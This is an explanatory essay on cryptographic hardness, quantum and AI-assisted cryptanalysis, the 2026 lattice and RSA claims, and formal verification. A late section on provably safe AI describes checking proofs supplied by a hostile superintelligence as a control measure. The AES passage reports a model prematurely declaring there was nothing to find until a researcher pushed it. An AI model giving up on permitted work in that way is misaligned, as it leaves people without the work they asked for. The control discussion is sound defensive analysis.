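- **Elliptic curves.** Adding a point on a curve to itself many times is easy, but working out how many times someone did it seems hard.
- **Codes.** The owner knows how to correct errors in a code that looks random to everyone else.
- **Lattices.** These are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many lattice schemes depend on equations with small errors. A school method solves exact equations such as 3x + 7y = 12 by combining them, but with hundreds of unknowns the errors add up as the equations combine, until they swamp the answer.

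Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expects AI to make more progress against public-key cryptography than against symmetric ciphers. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, he argues that designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers quick to apply and hard to untangle, so adding many hours of machine intelligence probably won't change much without entirely new techniques. AI might even help designers strengthen these ciphers. Public-key cryptography depends on a handful of convenient mathematical objects, and Green thinks too few people have studied even older schemes such as RSA for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He also raises the possibility that we live in Minicrypt, a hypothetical world in which every public-key scheme would eventually fail.

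The history of factoring supports him. Mathematicians have used the structure of numbers to find methods so much faster than brute force that an RSA key needs about 3,072 bits to match a 128-bit AES key. Still, the same structure makes reductions possible, which let cryptographers show what else would have to be true if someone broke a scheme such as Rabin's. A flaw in AES might have no consequences elsewhere in mathematics, so confidence in AES depends more on the skill of the people who have tried and failed to break it, and a much more capable attacker would be a new kind of test.

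### Hardness depends on the machine

Shor's method would let a large quantum computer factor numbers that ordinary computers can't in practice. It works by finding a repeating pattern. For example, when the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) are divided by 8,633, the remainders repeat every 528 steps. Halfway through the cycle, 2²⁶⁴ leaves a remainder of 6,498. The numbers on either side of it are 6,497 = 73 × 89 and 6,499 = 67 × 97, and their factors include the two secret primes of 8,633, 89 and 97.

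An ordinary computer can easily do every step here except find the length of the cycle, which is enormous when the primes have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many powers at once. Shor's method then makes the amplitudes cancel almost everywhere except at values that reveal the cycle's length. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve schemes. AES has no such cycle to exploit, and the best general quantum attack on it is Grover's search.

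The size of the quantum computer needed for this is an engineering estimate, and it has fallen quickly. Physical qubits, the quantum version of bits, make so many errors that a machine needs a large group of them to form each reliable qubit. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025, Gidney reduced the estimated number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of less than a week.

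Aaronson's *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* discusses a still lower estimate of the qubits needed. The estimate has fallen two-hundredfold, from 20 million to 100,000, because of better plans for a machine that nobody has built. Aaronson had warned the researchers that journalists would misread their draft and think they had already broken RSA-2048. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November 2026 that used AI to make the theoretical attack more efficient again.

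An eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break their encryption, so the defence has to be in place before then. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. They include ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that Chrome, Safari, Signal, iMessage and OpenSSH already support or use ML-KEM, while ML-DSA is spreading more slowly. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

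Both standards use lattices, and nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard for quantum computers. The standards' lattices also have extra algebraic structure, which saves space and time. In ML-KEM, 256 numbers determine a block of 65,536 coefficients that a generic lattice scheme would have to list separately. Ryan notes that the most practical attacks ignore this structure.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum method that does exploit the structure but beats older attacks only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the real standards, the method needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the work lowered Anthropic's long-term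 confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. This fits Green's view that the danger lies in the structure.

The review group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, preferably in hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. An attacker has to break every part of a well-designed hybrid. Signatures can also avoid lattices. NIST's third standard of August 2024, SLH-DSA, needs only a secure hash function, so such signatures could remain secure even in Minicrypt.

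### How close is anyone to proving hardness?

To replace these assumptions with theorems, mathematicians need lower bounds, which are proofs that every method of solving a problem takes at least a certain number of steps. They have very few strong ones. As of 2022, the best general lower bound for an explicit problem in NP was about 3.1n logic gates for a circuit with n input bits, but cryptography needs a bound that grows faster than any polynomial. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) complained in June that almost 40 years of work had failed to produce such a bound even for some severely restricted circuits.

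Cryptography itself is part of the reason P ≠ NP is hard to prove. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1994 that many techniques for proving lower bounds on circuit size would also provide a quick test for telling functions with small circuits from random ones. If strong one-way functions exist, cryptographers can use them to build functions that have small circuits but pass every quick test for randomness, so those techniques can't prove P ≠ NP.

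AI systems have recently made progress on related questions. OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results in October 2026, including a claimed proof that many problems are NP-hard even to solve approximately. Such a proof is another reduction. It shows that a problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but not that any problem in NP is hard. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, noticed that the list lacked a proof of P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying". It also lacked a proof that NEXP, a class believed to be far larger than NP, contains problems with no polynomial-size circuits.

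The closest result so far concerns VP and VNP, the algebraic versions of P and NP that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979. For the two-by-two matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, elimination computes the determinant quickly, but nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent. Written out in full, the permanent of a 13-by-13 matrix has more than six billion terms. Valiant conjectured that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a claim written VP ≠ VNP.

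After slow progress, Limaye, Srinivasan and Tavenas made a breakthrough in 2021, proving a lower bound larger than any polynomial for circuits with a fixed number of layers (The Hindu, *IIT Bombay faculty takes a shot at a long-standing problem*). Another approach rewrites the permanent of an n-by-n matrix as the determinant of a larger matrix. Valiant's conjecture roughly requires the larger matrix's size to grow faster than any polynomial in n, but *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) gives n²/2 as the best proven lower bound.

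Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model improved related lower bounds. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists new bounds for circuits and for formulas, which are circuits that cannot reuse intermediate results. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson was most excited by the circuit bound, which grows as n² log log n. The input is a matrix with n² entries, so this bound is barely more than the work of reading it.

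On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI posted separate proofs of the full VP ≠ VNP conjecture. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* says that Anthropic was about six hours ahead and that the proofs take different approaches. Both companies also supplied Lean versions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, but that there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians.

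Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) nevertheless counts the result among the year's unverified AI proofs. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as verification. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program in Lean checks each logical step, and that versions of this core in different programming languages guard against bugs. No checker can confirm that the formal statement means the same as Valiant's conjecture, and NDTV reports that Anthropic's own documentation says so. Someone has to check this by reading the definitions, which is much less work than reading the proof. With two different proofs and several checkers, the result is probably right, but it is not yet as secure as a theorem that specialists have studied.

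Even a correct proof that VP ≠ VNP would not establish P ≠ NP. Valiant's circuits can only add and multiply, while a real program can also inspect the individual bits of a number and vary its next step accordingly. Peter Bürgisser showed around 2000 that, assuming a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, VP = VNP would give every problem in NP polynomial-size circuits. People who believe that NP contains hard problems therefore already expected VP ≠ VNP, and proving it does not rule out fast programs for those problems. RBC-Ukraine reports that Varun Kanade of Oxford University thinks the work may bring researchers closer to resolving P versus NP, although they will probably need new approaches. Aaronson was more hopeful. According to Root.cz, he wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away.

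A one-way function requires still more, because a cryptographer needs to generate hard instances together with their answers. The permanent may be hard to compute, but the conjecture provides no way to make such instances. A proof of P ≠ NP would not establish that one-way functions exist either, since we could still be in Heuristica or Pessiland. Even a proof that they exist would not rule out a flaw in AES, because the proof might apply to a different function.

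## How far have AI systems weakened real cryptographic schemes?

Cryptographers were breaking schemes that their colleagues trusted long before AI systems could help. The best-known recent case is SIKE, a post-quantum scheme that let two computers agree on a secret key. By July 2022, SIKE, which used an approach from 2011, had reached the fourth round of NIST's open contest for post-quantum standards, in which researchers spend years attacking each other's entries. That month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key of the smallest proposed size in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

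A SIKE key was a secret map from one elliptic curve to another. Finding such a map from the two curves alone still seems hard, but to make the key exchange work, each side also had to publish where its map sent certain points. Castryck and Decru realised that they could combine this extra information with a theorem Ernst Kani had proved in 1997 to test guesses about the map one small piece at a time. Longer keys didn't help much, and even the largest proposed size took less than a day to break. In the eleven years before this attack, no published attack had come close to breaking the proposed key sizes.

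Earlier in 2022, Ward Beullens had taken 53 hours on a laptop to recover a key of Rainbow, a signature scheme in the third round of the same contest.

Some claimed breaks are quickly shown to be wrong. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that seemed to solve some of the lattice problems used in cryptography. Other researchers soon found a bug, and Chen withdrew the claim (Schneier on Security, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, 2024).

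### A benchmark built from old contests

Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks that take less computation than brute force. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tests how well AI models do this on 191 schemes, mostly from four NIST contests. For each scheme, the model gets the source code and plays a game against a program that holds the secret key and answers only permitted requests, such as "encrypt this message". The model has to write an attack program, which the benchmark then reruns against fresh keys. The attack counts as successful if it wins the game, so nobody has to judge whether an argument is sound.

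Practical attacks already existed for 49 of the schemes. Of the five models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke the most of these, 42 (86%), and the open-weights model GLM-5.2 broke the fewest, 32 (65%). When a model failed, it had usually found the right kind of weakness but ran out of budget before it had a working program.

These percentages overstate the threat to schemes that people use. Nearly all of the 49 had dropped out of their contests in the first or second round, with SIKE the main exception. The attacks had also already been published, so a model might have remembered them. The researchers checked for this by reading the logs of the successful runs. In many cases the model had found a different weakness or a variant of the published attack, which is evidence of real skill.

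Nobody had published a practical attack on the other 142 schemes. The models broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength, and between 24 and 61 of the weakened variants. Some of the full-strength breaks, such as those of LIMA and DAGS, exploited details the designers had left unspecified. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the five models tested, had proposed many of the weakened variants, and the weakening sometimes introduced a bug that the models then exploited. The number of broken variants is therefore an unreliable measure of cryptanalytic skill.

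Two of the findings appear to be new. SpoC is a cipher for small devices that also detects tampering. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 independently found how to recover its entire 128-bit key, using the same two requests. KINDI is a lattice-based encryption scheme whose designers had published a proof that it was secure even against attackers who can request decryptions. Mythos 5 found that an attacker can learn about the key from how the owner's computer reacts to altered messages, which exposed an error in the proof. Neither scheme won the contest it was entered in.

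Three of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models. This matters less than it would for a benchmark graded by people, because outsiders can run the attacks themselves.

### HAWK

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme. It is the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates in the third round of NIST's current signature contest, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI just cracked post quantum* (2026). HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a simple lattice, and its private key is the transformation that removes the disguise.

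As with SIKE, the attack on HAWK depended on a theorem that had already been published. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the key, but they left open whether an attacker could find one. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, did so, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

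The symmetry halves the effective length of a HAWK key. The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the key size would restore the original security, but small keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal.

Cryptographers measure strength in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the work that the best known attack needs. Anthropic says the strength of HAWK-256 fell from 64 bits to 38, which reduces the work by a factor of about 67 million. The accompanying technical paper measures the work in the attack's main step in two other ways, which give falls from 62 bits to 38 and from 74 to 52. The loss is between 22 and 26 bits on all three measures.

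HAWK-256 is meant only for cryptanalysts to attack. The sizes proposed for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, are still impractical to attack, and no product uses HAWK yet.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it. The human supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and eventually convinced the first.

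### Ciphers with fewer rounds

In the same July announcement, Anthropic reported an attack on a reduced-round version of AES, the standard symmetric cipher. Cryptanalysts often study a cipher with some of its rounds removed to measure progress long before anyone can attack the full version. The work required rises steeply with each round. Fluri and colleagues list the best earlier attacks on AES-128 as taking about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2⁹⁹ for seven. Full AES-128 has ten rounds, and the best published attack on all ten is only about four times faster than brute force.

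Mythos Preview improved the seven-round attack. The earlier method builds an enormous table of intermediate results and searches it for a match. At one stage, the attacker has to try all 256 possibilities for an unknown value. Mythos Preview found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker can skip the guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other savings partly offset this, and the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of eight to ten bits.

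The attack also requires the owner of the key to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing. A device that encrypted a trillion blocks a second would take about 1.3 trillion years.

Mythos Preview got better results against two other reduced ciphers:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in full cipher | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen blocks | Same requirement, 200–800 times faster |
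| LEA | 13 | 24 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 | 32 | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages, 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical to run |

An attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for devices with little power, went from impossible to routine. In July, Anthropic was still studying the attack and said that some keys were harder to recover than others. The model also improved attacks on three other designs, including the old hash function SHA-1, by less than tenfold.

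Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), called the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality". They differ in how easily people can check them. Anthropic's researchers could run the HAWK attack to see whether it found the key, but nobody can run the AES attack, so they had to check its reasoning line by line. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers who were not cryptographers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

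The model first concluded that there was nothing to find in the most studied block cipher in existence. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a good deal of prompting. The researcher later directed the model to seven rounds of the cipher and sent three more short messages telling it not to settle for easy targets. The model produced the central idea three days after the last of these messages and had written about a billion tokens (word fragments) by the time it finished.

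### Attacks that check themselves

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), a team led from Tsinghua University, noticed the same reluctance. Their preprint of 20 November, *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, describes models that give up whenever the literature reports that a route is blocked. It also describes the opposite failure, in which a model produces a long theoretical attack containing a subtle mistake. To catch such mistakes, the team has the model start with a version of the problem small enough to run the attack on, and move to harder versions only after the attack works.

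One member of the team, Xiaoyun Wang, led the work that broke the widely used hash function MD5 two decades ago. A collision is a pair of messages that a hash function turns into the same fingerprint, and an attacker who finds one may be able to swap one signed document for another.

The preprint reports 13 practical results on reduced versions of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard, and on hash functions built from AES-128. The most striking is a collision for a six-round version of Keccak with a 160-bit output, which had been an open public challenge for fifteen years. Finding such a collision without exploiting any weakness would take about 2⁸⁰ attempts. The full version of this variant has 22 rounds, and SHA-3 has 24 rounds and a larger internal state, so the result is still far from breaking the standard.

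The team also found a collision in a hash function built from seven rounds of AES, which took 9.17 seconds on a laptop. This is a different problem from the one in Anthropic's seven-round result, because the hash function has no secret key and the attacker can compute every step. A collision would not help anyone read an encrypted message.

Liu and colleagues printed both colliding Keccak messages, each 638 bits long, so anyone can compute and compare their fingerprints. Readers have to rely more on the team's own account of how it found them. The team reports that using the models cost under $1,000 in total, not counting the computers that ran the attacks, and that people contributed little beyond the targets and the hardware.

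### The lattice claims

NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the hardness of structured lattice problems, which several people claimed to have broken in 2026. A paper in May claimed to break ML-KEM and several other schemes, but *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports that two experts soon found fatal flaws. One of them pointed out that the quantity the ML-KEM attack tries to compute doesn't depend on the secret key, so computing it can't reveal anything about the key.

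In August, Daniel Simon, whose quantum algorithm from the 1990s inspired Shor's, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum method for the dihedral coset problem. Such a method would undermine much of lattice cryptography. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) describes the claim and its refutation by Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry, who argued that Simon's approach could not work. The refutation came with a version in Lean. Simon posted a revised draft in October, but the three had not withdrawn their objection.

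Gupte (2026) then made progress on a related problem in *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem*, and says that the main algorithm came from a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The algorithm is not an attack on lattice cryptography, because it needs a very large number of certain quantum states and the known way of producing them from a lattice problem yields too few.

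Anthropic published its four lattice papers on 30 November, two weeks after showing the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) quotes an unnamed reviewer as saying that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise".

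A simplified example shows how such an algorithm can be a major advance and still be useless in practice. Suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁴. When n is 256, the old method takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. The two take the same number of steps at n = 65,536, and the new method is faster only above that size. Anthropic's algorithm has a different formula, but it is also slower than the old method at the key sizes people use.

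ML-KEM and ML-DSA also don't grow in the way that would help the attack most. Both schemes are made of blocks of size n, and their more secure versions use more blocks while keeping n at 256. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026), which summarises the review group's assessment, explains that the new result matters when n grows.

According to the review group, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An Earth-mass computer running at Lloyd's maximum rate would need about 10²¹⁸ years to perform that many.

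News reports disagreed about how large a machine the attack would need. NPR wrote that it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, while Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* (2026) said billions of reliable qubits. The number of qubits, which determines the machine's size, is easy to confuse with the number of operations, which determines how much work it has to do. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) says the attack would take at least a 302-digit number of operations, which agrees with the review group, because 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. Thoughtworks also cites an analysis by the internet company Cloudflare, which found that at real sizes the attack would need more resources than our galaxy contains.

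The result does weaken an argument for the standards. ML-KEM's designers had estimated its strength as if its lattices had no special structure, because the best known attacks didn't use that structure. The cr.yp.to blog (2026), which has long been critical of ML-KEM, quoted this reasoning in June. The reasoning still holds at practical sizes, but there is now an attack that uses the structure for very large n. *Beyond LWE* (2026), which examines what would survive a break of the dihedral coset problem, similarly says that earlier quantum algorithms for structured lattices matter for the theory behind the schemes but don't reduce their security in practice.

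Anthropic's other three papers support unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. The company also said it had tried and failed to extend the attack to widely deployed schemes, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) prints in full.

The review group expects others to improve the attack soon. Improvements could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether they reduce the resources the attack needs at real key sizes. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published a Lean version of the main claims. However, Knodel points out that a machine-checked proof of a theorem doesn't necessarily establish the security consequences people draw from it.

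Attacks for ordinary computers have also improved, but only slightly. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives methods whose running time has an exponent proportional to n divided by ln ln n. That divisor is about 1.8 when n is 512 and 2.6 when n is a million, so the advantage over plain exponential growth is tiny at any size a computer could handle.

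The review group mentioned other recent attacks of this kind, which build on OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. When OpenAI announced that result in October, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams asked whether it affected encryption. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI had checked and was reasonably sure the result broke nothing. That still appears to be right, but within about five weeks people had used the result to weaken a cryptographic assumption in theory.

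### The rumour that RSA had fallen

In the week before Anthropic published its papers, many people came to believe that an AI laboratory had broken RSA. The rumour spread from the blog of the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. On 24 November he wrote in a comment that he had heard "many, many rumors" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had a polynomial-time method for factoring on ordinary computers, but that he didn't know how far to believe them. He later struck the comment out and, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), asked people not to cite it as confirmation.

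He did not withdraw a broader claim. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that on 25 November he posted that he was virtually certain the laboratories had one or more "bombshells" for cryptography, citing what he called several reliable sources. He was much less confident about what they were. Two days later he wrote that he had specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that would not immediately endanger deployed systems. That description fits the lattice papers well.

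People dropped these qualifications as the story spread on social media. On 28 November an app developer wrote that he had heard a laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people". On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the new review group's website without explanation. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026) reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency was looking into the claim by the following day.

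Two real results made the rumour more believable. In September, Weis had used Claude to help factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number that had been a public challenge, according to Infobae's *Rumores de un avance clave de la Inteligencia Artificial en criptografía desataron* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that the work used up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips. RSA keys in normal use have 617 digits. Factoring one would take tens of billions of times as much work as RSA-896, by the usual running-time formula for the best known method.

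Google then published a new factoring algorithm on 25 November. Aaronson considered it an important theoretical result with no practical use for breaking encryption.

Nothing published by early December breaks RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had an advance copy of Anthropic's main result, said publicly on 30 November that it did not concern RSA. The Block reports that he later asked why the company had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the laboratories' silence had made the situation "a clown show", according to Tom's Hardware.

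The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that, after the NSA called for faster migration, the investor Nic Carter suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way to factor on ordinary computers, or that the agency might simply be worried about lattices. The report by Caputo, Pantazi and Kay of confirmed encryption flaws suggests that the laboratories may have unpublished results, but no one has produced evidence that these include a fast factoring method.

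### Is a year without a break reassuring?

No one has publicly broken full-strength AES, SHA-3, RSA-2048, ML-KEM or ML-DSA on existing hardware. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR that people should encourage the best AI models to try, because surviving such attempts is the only thing that would make us trust cryptography more. On this view, people should be more confident in the standards because they have passed a much harder test than they faced before 2026.

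The argument is strongest for AES. Adding the seventh round increases the work needed for the best attack by nearly 60 bits, and Mythos Preview cut the work for the seven-round attack by eight to ten bits. Attacks on well-studied symmetric ciphers have usually improved by a few bits or a round at a time, so people would probably get some warning before the full cipher was broken.

SIKE's users had no warning before it was broken. A public-key scheme can lose all its security when someone notices how to exploit its structure, and how far the best known attacks were from breaking it may not indicate how safe it was. An attack that exploited one symmetry halved HAWK's effective key length. RSA has survived far longer than either scheme. Anthropic failed to extend its lattice attack to ML-KEM, but that doesn't rule out a different attack next year.

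Anthropic says that in a single year its models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. The company benefits when people think its models are powerful, but the HAWK attack works when run, and the Tsinghua team got checkable results with far less money. Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point told Infosecurity Magazine to expect more such results, "possibly in the systems we rely on most".

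The lack of a break is reassuring only to the extent that models have tried hard to find one, and outsiders mostly don't know how hard they have tried. If a laboratory spent $100 million attacking ML-KEM and failed, that would be good evidence of the scheme's strength, but failure after an afternoon's work would be almost none. Laboratories have so far mostly published their successes. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* argues that they will need to share what they tried, what withstood attack and how much effort they made.

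AI systems are producing successful results faster than people can check them. Anthropic says its researchers spent the vast majority of their time on this work checking Claude's results, and it expects the same to happen across academic cryptography. Researchers can check an attack on a small or weakened scheme by running it. For a full-strength standard, an early warning is likely to be a theoretical attack that no one can run, so specialists have to read it. Similarly, Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, told the Wall Street Journal that quantum attacks are hard to verify because the machines they need don't exist yet, The Free Press Journal reports.

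This delay hurts defenders more than attackers, because an attacker who has found a practical break only needs to try it, while defenders have to work out which of many claims are true before they replace a scheme that millions of devices use.

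## Can a computer system be proved secure against every attacker?

It is possible to prove what a particular program does, even though nobody has proved that AES or ML-KEM is hard to break. Formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification under stated assumptions. Such a proof covers every input, including ones that only a superintelligent attacker would think of, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. The proof also needs no hardness assumption, so it holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

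### A proof about a door lock

Imagine a keypad lock with a four-digit code. Its program first sets a variable called *open* to true. It then compares the typed digits with the code, one position at a time, and sets *open* to false whenever two digits differ. After the fourth comparison, it pulls back the bolt if *open* is still true.

To verify the lock, we first write a specification that requires the program to pull back the bolt if all four digits match, and never otherwise. We also need a model of the machine, which defines what each instruction does. In this model, for example, a variable keeps its value until the program changes it.

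The proof shows that the program meets the specification. It works by showing that after k comparisons, *open* is true exactly when the first k digits match. This holds at the start, when k is 0, because no digits have differed yet. If it holds after k comparisons, it also holds after k + 1, because the program sets *open* to false if the next two digits differ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. So after four comparisons, *open* is true exactly when all four digits match, as the specification requires.

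A tester would have to try 10,000 entries against each of 10,000 codes to show the same thing. Testing a 100-digit code this way would be infeasible, but the proof would hardly change.

The proof rules out some real mistakes. If the programmer had made the loop stop when it ran out of typed digits, anyone could get in by pressing Enter without typing a digit. The proof fails for this version because the loop can end before comparing any digits, when the main claim doesn't cover any of the code's four digits. No wrong entry opens the correct lock, so no attacker can find one.

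A burglar can still try all 10,000 codes, because the specification sets no limit on attempts. A program that stops checking at the first wrong digit also meets the specification, although its timing reveals how many digits were right. The machine model leaves out drills, faulty chips and owners who tell a friend the code. The specification may also be badly written. If it required only that the right code opens the door, a program that always opened the door would meet it.

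Finally, we need a way to check the proof. In a fully formal proof, every step applies one of a short list of logical rules, so a small program can check each step. The software that searches for the proof can be large and buggy, because the checker rejects any invalid step.

### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and finding a valid one can take a huge search or great insight. Checking a proof takes time proportional to its length. A checker for Metamath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics, fits in 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in an afternoon.

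Suppose a hostile superintelligence offers to write the control program for a power station, along with a proof that the program never lets the pressure exceed a safe level. If a working proof checker accepts the proof, the program meets that specification whatever the AI wanted, because even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. The AI can still refuse to help.

Under this plan, people write the specifications with AI help, and AI systems write the programs and proofs. Each program carries its own proof, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, and the hardware runs only programs that come with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to verify a large neural network directly. They would use networks to discover useful methods and then convert those methods into ordinary code.

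In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) describes a small demonstration of this conversion. His group trained a neural network to add binary numbers and extracted a Python program from it. They used Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to prove that the program adds every pair of numbers correctly.

In the same talk, Tegmark makes a stronger claim. He wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", and his examples include a designer pandemic and a nuclear war started by hackers.

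Proving that a physical device is secure is much harder than proving that its program is correct. A theorem about the program in an electronic lock covers only symbols, while a theorem about the door would have to cover the steel, the electronics and every tool a burglar might bring. The laws of physics rule out some attacks, such as any that need signals faster than light, but they don't rule out drilling through the door. Supporters of proving systems secure have proposed hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, but engineers can find out whether a real sensor detects every kind of tampering only by testing the device.

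### What verified systems have withstood

The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Klein et al. (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Functional correctness means the code always follows its abstract specification, so the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation.

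The 2009 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of C it covered. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including one-time research. Zhang et al. (2026) note in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that the proofs have since had to grow and change along with the kernel.

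Later proofs showed that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality, meaning that programs can't change or read data without permission. On some processors, the proofs also cover the binary code, so users don't have to trust the C compiler.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong:

- **Unverified code.** About 340 lines of assembly for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code have no proof.
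- **Hardware.** The processor has to work as its manual describes, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- **Devices with direct access to memory.** A network card, for example, can write to memory without going through the processor. If its driver is faulty, it could overwrite the kernel.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers proved the conditions they thought necessary for memory to behave normally, but no checker can confirm that they thought of all of them.
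- **Leaks outside the model.** The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing.

The developers also assume that their logic is consistent and their checker is correct, but they consider the other assumptions much more likely to fail. Listing the assumptions helps defenders concentrate on a few hundred lines of assembly and a handful of statements about hardware, though an intelligent attacker can use the same list to decide where to start.

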